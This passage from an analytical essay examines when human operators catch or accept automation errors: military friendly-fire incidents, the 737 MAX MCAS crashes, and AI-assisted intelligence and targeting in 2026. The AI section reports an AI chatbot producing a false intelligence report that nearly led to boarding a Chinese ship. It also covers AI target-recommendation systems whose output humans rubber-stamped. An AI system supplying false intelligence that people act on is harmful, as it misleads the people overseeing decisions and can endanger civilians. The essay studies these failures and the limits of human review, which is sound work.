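Hawley doubts that more control would help much without better crews. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. He had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on this mode at lower altitudes. But after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an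 Army briefing, according to which Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Even good training may not be enough, because of the limits on sustained attention that Bainbridge described. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

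After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came. If they had, the rule would have left troops exposed, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used similar machines but had opposite biases about them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training consisted of "rote drills" and did not exercise judgement. On Aegis ships, several sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning. On this account, Army crews accepted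 Patriot's errors, while a Navy crew overrode correct readings.

The contrast is plausible, but it rests on two Patriot incidents and one Aegis incident, which were 15 years apart and involved different threats. Distrust of the equipment did not make the Navy slow to fire. The same manual told crews that if time was short and they received no correct IFF reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

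### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 an Aegis crew made the kind of error that Kahn and colleagues associate with Patriot. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on it. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

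The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found that the ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing intermittently. Air Force Times adds that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship's crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

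The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, because reports of the faults had not gone up the chain of command properly. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

The first objections came too late to save the first jet. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. According to TWZ, people on the *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The ship fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, so only an immediate order could have stopped the second. It also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

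Despite the equipment problems, the investigators judged the captain's decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and another said the service had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

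This was an accepted error, because the crew interpreted missing IFF replies as if the equipment were working. The crew that shot down the Tornado had made a similar inference. A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may only mean that a transponder or receiver has failed. The closest available denominator for the *Gettysburg* is a Navy count of more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on its forces since October 2023, which covers many ships.

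### Psychology, training or procurement

Ding traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to the way the Pentagon buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials set the requirements first, contractors build to them, and operators try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements for Aegis in one meeting of a few hours, which he thought was a poor way to design a display. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the fault or covered it in training. This is Ding's best evidence, because the people responsible knew about the problem and the crew that fired on the Tornado could not have corrected it.

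Ding's comparison is less convincing evidence of how much procurement matters. It compares three accidents with one success, the software the Air Force used to plan the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The waterfall process produced many military systems, including ones that worked well, so finding that it produced the systems involved in three accidents doesn't show how much it raised the risk.

Ding also argues that more experienced Patriot operators would have had too little time and information to do much better. The British board's findings suggest otherwise in the Tornado's case, because a crew that had learned to expect false alarms might have waited, and waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and a crew can't learn when to take that risk from drills that reward speed.

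Psychology explains the most about the *Vincennes*, where consoles around the room showed the correct altitude and most of the errors fitted the belief that a fighter was attacking. The missing indicator made errors easier, but it doesn't explain why an experienced officer never looked at his own console. Psychology explains less about the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down followed its training and rules. Later experiments on automation bias help to explain why people accept a machine's label, but in 2003 the Army was teaching its crews to do so. On the *Gettysburg*, software faults and poor reporting left the crew short of information, and the captain failed to make up for this. The Navy responded with software repairs and 15 training initiatives.

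### Crews that held fire

These inquiries mention only in passing the crews that rightly held fire. The Department of Defense inquiry records that on 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. Minutes before the shootdown, the *Vincennes* challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, whose crew replied that they were on a search mission and would keep clear, and the ship did not fire at it.

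Neither case counts as a catch, because both aircraft really were military and there is no sign that a machine had mislabelled them. The case of the third Super Hornet would count if someone on the *Gettysburg* recognised it as friendly, minutes after the same crew had accepted the same error twice. But Air Force Times does not say why the ship did not fire, and the crew may not have reached the point of firing.

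## Airline crews facing a fault in the automation

Between October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led the same automatic system to push the nose down on three Boeing 737 MAX flights, each with a different crew. One crew switched the system off and landed. The other two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. These three flights are easier to compare than shootdowns, in which each crew faced a different threat with different equipment.

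### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was high. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots also adjust the stabilizer themselves, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

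The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. A pilot could stop or reverse the nose-down trim with a switch on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, so a faulty sensor could keep the cycle going indefinitely. Two cutout switches disconnected the trim motor, and the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

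The false reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's displayed airspeed and altitude differ from the first officer's. All of this began before MCAS activated, and none of these alerts indicated a problem with the trim.

### Lion Air 43

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 43 left Bali for Jakarta with 182 passengers. Engineers had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement read about 20° too high. Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair firm had miscalibrated the sensor and that Lion Air's maintenance staff had probably not tested it when they installed it (AviTrader, 2019).

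KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the crew responded when the stick shaker started as the aircraft took off. The captain, who had discussed the new sensor with an engineer beforehand, worked out that his display was wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were right. He then went through the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. As he reached for the handbook, a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving.

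The first officer trimmed the nose up, but each time he stopped, the nose went down again. After three automatic activations, he said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain recognised a runaway stabilizer, meaning trim that moves without a pilot's command, and switched off the trim motor with the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, the nose-down trim resumed almost at once, and he switched the motor off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker rattling for about 96 minutes, a decision that KNKT called highly unusual.

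The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) credits the third pilot with telling the crew to cut the motor's power. In KNKT's later account, he only warned of the dive, and the captain thought of using the switches to cut the power. In both accounts, he was free to observe because he had no flying duties when the other two pilots were busiest.

### The incomplete log entry

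After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeeds and altitudes had disagreed and that a warning light for the control-feel system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches, which someone had returned to their normal position. The rules required him to report every known or suspected defect. KNKT attributes the omission to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the altitude warning, and the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same faulty sensor.

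The captain told the airline more through other channels. He mentioned a trim system "running to the wrong direction" in his electronic safety report and sent the same information to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia. The safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 a.m., after Lion Air 610 had crashed.

The crew of Lion Air 43 caught the error in flight, but its source remained in the aircraft and they did not warn the next crew. A fuller log entry might have led engineers to the sensor, or at least shown the next pilots that the cutout switches worked. It would not have guaranteed a safe flight. AviTrader quotes an Indonesian investigator who counted nine contributing factors and thought that removing any one might have prevented the accident.

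### Lion Air 610

Lion Air 610 took off at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted, and the first officer told the captain that their airspeed readings disagreed, and then that their altitude readings did too. About a minute after take-off the captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond.

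At 6:22:33, when the flaps had fully retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. Extending the flaps kept MCAS from acting, although there is no sign that the crew knew this. They later retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and at 6:25:27 MCAS started again.

KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over about the next five minutes. The captain countered nearly all of them himself and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. In effect, he caught the same error repeatedly without removing its cause. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, told the captain there wasn't one, then found it on page 10.1 and read it aloud between radio calls.

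At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The timeline records no warning about how much trimming was needed. The first officer trimmed in bursts of one to four seconds, which was not enough to counter MCAS, and the stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3 in under 50 seconds (lower numbers mean more nose-down). He was pulling with up to 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was soon falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The crew never used the cutout switches in the about nine minutes they had after MCAS first activated.

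### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described the repeated nose-down trim that a bad sensor could cause and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 should have been better informed than either Lion Air crew. But *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French investigation agency BEA, says that the airline relied on an electronic document system that could not show whether pilots had understood the new material.

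The flight left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reports that the fault began seconds after lift-off, when the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° and the stick shaker started. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt and stayed on for 32 seconds, lowering the nose to reach a false minimum speed.

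MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain trimmed up for only two. When MCAS activated again, he trimmed up for nine seconds, which undid the second activation but not the first. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They cut power to the trim motor about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated.

MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer, but the stabilizer was still set well nose-down, and the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines were still at take-off thrust. As the aircraft passed its 340-knot speed limit, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working. Two and a half minutes after the cutout, the crew evidently switched the trim motor back on, because the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which would have been impossible with it off. They did not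 trim for long enough, and MCAS activated for the last time. The recording stopped 23 seconds later.

| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess in left sensor's reading | about 20° | about 20° | up to 59° |
| Alerts | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreement, control-feel light | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreement, control-feel light | Stick shaker, speed and altitude disagreement, master caution |
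| Use of cutout switches | After at least three activations | Never | After two activations, then reversed |
| Time from first activation to crash | Landed safely | About 9 minutes | Under 4 minutes |
| Deaths | 0 | 189 | 157 |

### Comparing the crews

The two Lion Air flights make the cleaner comparison because they were a night apart and had the same aircraft, sensor and size of error. The crew of Lion Air 43 landed, so the fault was survivable at that size, and what the crews did clearly mattered. It is much harder to say why one crew did better. On Lion Air 43, the captain knew about the new sensor, the pilot with the good instruments was flying, and a third pilot was watching. Any of these could have made the difference, or the captain may just have noticed the moving trim at the right moment.

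The crew of Ethiopian 302 recognised the fault sooner than the crew of Lion Air 43 and used the cutout switches after fewer activations. They still crashed, because they had not first trimmed the aircraft back to where they could fly it without heavy force, and the aircraft's speed then made the problem worse. Although the crew rightly distrusted the automation, this case does not count as a catch.

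Three flights are too few to establish a catch rate. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, even assuming the flights were equally difficult, which they weren't. The flights are also a selected group. Lion Air 43 became widely known because the same aircraft crashed the next day and its flight recorder held data from both flights. If another crew had cut off the trim and written an equally thin log entry, investigators might never have heard of it. Accident files also leave out most of the malfunctions that crews handle on ordinary flights.

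### The pilots Boeing assumed

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing rated the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it with the normal controls without unusual skill or strength, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow memorised procedures. Boeing also assumed that if the nose-down trim continued, pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches. It made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

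One hazard Boeing assessed was a three-second runaway. The captain first trimmed back about 11 seconds after MCAS started on Lion Air 610, and about 14 seconds after it started on Ethiopian 302. But slow reactions to one activation don't fully explain the crashes. KNKT notes that Boeing had also let MCAS run to its limit and beyond in the simulator, and the pilots could recover with the control column alone. The main simulated cases started with a correctly trimmed aircraft, whereas on Ethiopian 302 the second activation began while the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. In 2016 Boeing raised the MCAS limit at low speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, but kept the same hazard rating after more simulator work and engineering analysis.

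The NTSB mainly criticized Boeing for not adequately considering how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer directly, without a false angle-of-attack reading, so the test pilots had only a trim problem to handle. The crews of all three flights already had a stick shaker and conflicting instruments. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for every alert a failure might produce, and set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

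Lion Air 610 fits this criticism well, because the first officer spent minutes on an airspeed checklist while the trim was the more urgent problem. The Indonesian investigators reached a similar view, noting in findings that AirInsight reproduces that MAX training had not covered the runaway procedure again and that no immediate indication linked the nose-down movement to it. But the NTSB inferred the effect of the alerts from the flights and earlier research. It did not compare crews with and without them, so it is unknown how many more crews would have caught the fault with fewer alerts.

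### Design failure or crew failure

The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash found fault with the aircraft's design, maintenance and crew. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) that the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch the problem.

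The Ethiopian report was more disputed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces its finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of the false reading. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the report blamed Boeing alone. The NTSB and the BEA had seen a draft and asked for a fuller account of the crew's performance. They were not satisfied with the changes, and the BEA complained that the final report linked to the wrong version of its comments.

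The BEA agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but thought the crew's actions also contributed, starting before MCAS first activated. The pilots had not followed the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when he should have left it off, trimmed too little and never reduced thrust. The first officer, who had only 361 flying hours, seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. In simulator sessions, other crews instinctively used as much electric trim as they needed to relieve the force on the controls. The BEA also wanted the report to examine the pilots' training and the airline's organisation.

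Its points about thrust and trim are persuasive because they explain why the cutout switches did not save the aircraft. The earlier mistakes would probably have mattered much less without MCAS. KNKT cites Boeing records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018. Twenty-one crews turned back, three diverted, five continued, and one crew's decision is unknown. Only one of the 30 flights, Lion Air 43, was on a MAX. None is known to have crashed, but the list omits Lion Air 610, so it may have excluded crashes. The records still suggest that crews can usually handle a false stall warning when nothing is pushing the nose down.

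Under the strict standard, neither crew caused its crash, because the first MCAS activation would have put the aircraft into a dive if nobody had been at the controls. Under the looser standard, both crews probably failed to prevent an avoidable crash, although the case against the Ethiopian crew is weaker for the period after they used the switches. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that its 2019 report on alerts did not analyse the pilots' actions, so the report is not evidence for or against them.

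Boeing later changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, activates once per false reading, and never trims further than a pilot can override with the control column. The new design relies much less on a pilot's ability to diagnose the fault.

### Two Airbus flights

False angle-of-attack data also affected Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. One of three units that supplied flight data sent brief false spikes, and the flight-control computers responded by pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, at first without effect, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before he recovered. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. The crew diverted to an airfield at Learmonth, in Western Australia, and everyone survived.

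The crew recovered the aircraft, but the dives injured more than 100 people, some of whom hit the cabin ceiling. Recovery was also easier than on the MAX. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet and each false command was brief, so the crew could regain control before finding the source of the fault.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers withdrew their normal stall protection. The aircraft was still flyable, and holding its pitch and engine power steady would probably have kept it safe. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, even though the airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes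 after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with Air France 447 because of the alerts, although the automation was pushing the nose down on the MAX and the pilots' own inputs caused the stall on Air France 447. French investigators had found that the A330's successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure, and they asked European regulators to study a dedicated warning.

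## AI-assisted intelligence and targeting since 2023

Pilots with a faulty sensor could at least feel the aircraft's nose drop. Officers acting on AI-assisted intelligence may have only a written report or an entry on a target list, and may not know that AI helped produce it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept it. The report was false, and the error had come from an AI chatbot. The incident became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

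An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product, so readers had little reason to ask how the analyst reached the conclusion.

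Four anonymous sources told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

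The analyst accepted the chatbot's error, and so did the officers who started preparing the operation, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. The officials who re-examined the report then caught the error.

Much about the episode is still unknown. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that nobody outside knows exactly how the officials discovered the error. This is the most important gap, because the catch was mostly luck if one officer happened to wonder where the claim came from. If the military instead always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the same check would probably catch the next false report.

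Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, using the term broadly to include trusting automated information too much. The episode fits that description, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the analyst ignored evidence against the chatbot's answer or did not check it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

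One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Catching the error prevented a boarding based on false intelligence, but a war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing, and nobody can know what those would have been.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official confirmation or denial seems to have followed. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quoted academics, one of whom warned about putting speed before verification.

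### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that an initial damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report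 in April. Members of Congress demanded its release, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by late November. The public therefore has no equivalent of the inquiries into the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* and relies mostly on leaks for an explanation.

The best-supported part of that explanation is that the target data were out of date. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s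 and still depends heavily on manual entry. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

A more serious allegation, from CNN's sources, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the software used to develop targets, and analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

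If this is right, the commanders accepted an error in the database and wrongly overrode a correct automated warning. But the warning was apparently about old intelligence in general, and nobody has reported that it identified this building as a school. Acting on it would have meant rechecking many targets or delaying some of the strikes.

The role of AI is less certain. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. During the war on Iran, it included Anthropic's Claude model. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

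None of this shows that Maven recommended the school. O'Connor mentions media reports that blame the strike partly on over-reliance on AI. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide. Both could be true, because a system that ranks targets can influence commanders without deciding for them. The false entry predated the war, and The Decoder notes that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Human planners using the same database could have made the same mistake, although a slower campaign would have given them more time to find it.

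It is also unclear how much human review the target received. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified it and, according to Military Times, were still waiting for an official explanation. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. But "target vetting", which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is optional, and The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether it took place. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

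After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the failure that investigators reportedly found, but Maven still can't correct the official database. New flags will also help only if commanders act on them, and CNN's sources described commanders who bypassed flags.

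### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the best-known account of hurried human approval. It reported that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants early in the Gaza war, which began in October 2023. According to Keating's summary of the report, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One intelligence officer told +972 of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

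The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. That rule may be compatible with the officers' accounts of what they did in practice, but the two sides disagree about what Lavender was for. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military's statement included no error rates or review times that would help resolve the disagreement.

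If the reported figures are right, human review should do far more good at this 10% error rate than where automation errs very rarely. At that rate, review reduces the total number of errors as long as the share of wrong targets the reviewer catches is more than nine times the share of correct targets they reject. If killing a civilian is much worse than missing a militant, review can be worthwhile even when the reviewer rejects a larger share of correct targets.

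If reviewers approve every target, the error rate stays at 10%, and an officer who approved 50 targets a day would approve about five wrong ones. To cut the error rate among approved targets to 1%, reviewers would have to catch about 91% of the errors, even if they never rejected a correct target. Checking that the target is a man can't come close to that, because it doesn't screen out male civilians.

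The reviewers seem to have lacked time and information. Boredom while waiting for a rare event doesn't explain this failure, because at 20 seconds per target, a wrong one would come up every three minutes or so. According to +972, staff arrived at the 10% estimate by checking a sample of several hundred targets by hand, so people could find many of the errors when they looked properly. If they missed some, the true error rate was higher.

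### Which errors become public

Several people told reporters about the Chinese ship, probably because the military had come so close to boarding it. If a colleague had questioned the analyst's report on the day it arrived, the incident might never have become news. Nobody outside the military knows how often reviewers remove a school from a target list.

The total number of errors is just as uncertain. Nobody has published a check of the other first-day targets, so one known mistake among 1,000 does not establish an error rate of 0.1%. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had not ordered the standard in-depth intelligence review after Minab, an omission they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the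 separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of earlier strikes in Somalia, found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the military introduced AI targeting, but other changes in the campaign could have caused the rise, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

### From judging to approving

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This is not the time each reviewer had, because planners can prepare a list in advance and many people can work on it at once. The number of people needed depends on how carefully they check:

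| Time per target | Targets one reviewer can check in eight hours | Reviewers needed to check 1,000 targets in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 125 |

A large military planning a war could probably find 125 people for a day. This supports the complaint of Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

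American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. Reviewing each target for an hour would take 50 people working eight hours every day, and targets found during the war can't wait for weeks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", though neither Feldstein nor O'Connor gave a figure.

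A reviewer who can't open the evidence behind each target can only judge whether the entry looks normal. The false report about the Chinese ship would have passed that test because AI had put it in the standard format. More time would help only if the reviewer also had other evidence, as the American officers did when they dismissed the false missile warning in 1979. Someone who spent an hour checking the Minab site in only the official database would still have found it listed as a naval facility, because the 2019 note was in a separate tool.

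## Operator saves missing from accident records

Most saves, unlike the one on Lion Air 43, are not followed by a crash that draws investigators' attention to them. Counts of operator saves and failures based on accident reports will therefore miss most of the saves, and can be very inaccurate.

Suppose an airline's automation develops 1,000 faults, each of which will cause a crash unless the crew stops it, and crews stop 990. Ten aircraft crash, and in all ten cases investigators find that the crew failed to stop the fault. The crews' true failure rate was 1%, but in the accident file it is 100%. It would also be 100% if crews had stopped only 500 faults. An analyst can't estimate how often cases end badly from a sample that includes only those that did. Statisticians call this problem *selection on outcome*.

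Accident files also contain wrong overrides, which make it possible for operators to do more harm than good. Here are two imaginary airlines with identical files:

| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous automation faults | 1,000 | 15 |
| Faults that crews caught | 990 | 5 |
| Crashes after a missed fault | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes after a wrong override | 10 | 10 |
| **Accidents on file** | **20** | **20** |
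| Crashes if the automation had flown alone | 1,000 | 15 |

Airline A's crews prevented 980 more crashes than they caused, while Airline B's crews caused five more than they prevented. Someone with only the accident files could not tell the two airlines apart, no matter how good the investigations were.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), compares the absence of operator saves from accident records to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that came back from missions. Abraham Wald realised that armour should go where these aircraft had no holes, not where the holes clustered, because aircraft hit in the unmarked places had not returned. Accident research has a similar gap because it leaves out the aircraft that landed safely.

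### Human error in 80% of accidents

*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) cites a 2001 estimate that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. Estimates vary with the aircraft and the definition. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) cites research that found that the flight crew was a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft.

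People have used such figures to argue for removing pilots. Holbrook and colleagues cite Uber's 2016 plan for air taxis, which described pilot error as a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Airlines A and B both have human error in 100% of their accidents, yet removing the crews would be a catastrophe at one and a small improvement at the other.

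The percentage can also rise without pilots getting any worse. Suppose that crew mistakes cause ten crashes and that another 40 come from engine failures and structural damage that no crew could have survived. Human error then causes 20% of crashes. If engineers eliminate 38 of the 40, it causes ten out of 12, or 83%. Jet engines and other systems have become much more reliable, so the 80% figure may be partly due to better machines.

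The figure helps in deciding which accidents to work on next. If most of the remaining accidents involve a crew's mistake, better training, clearer displays or more automation might prevent some of them. But each of those changes could also eliminate some operator saves, and accident records don't show how many saves there are.

### Why saves go unrecorded

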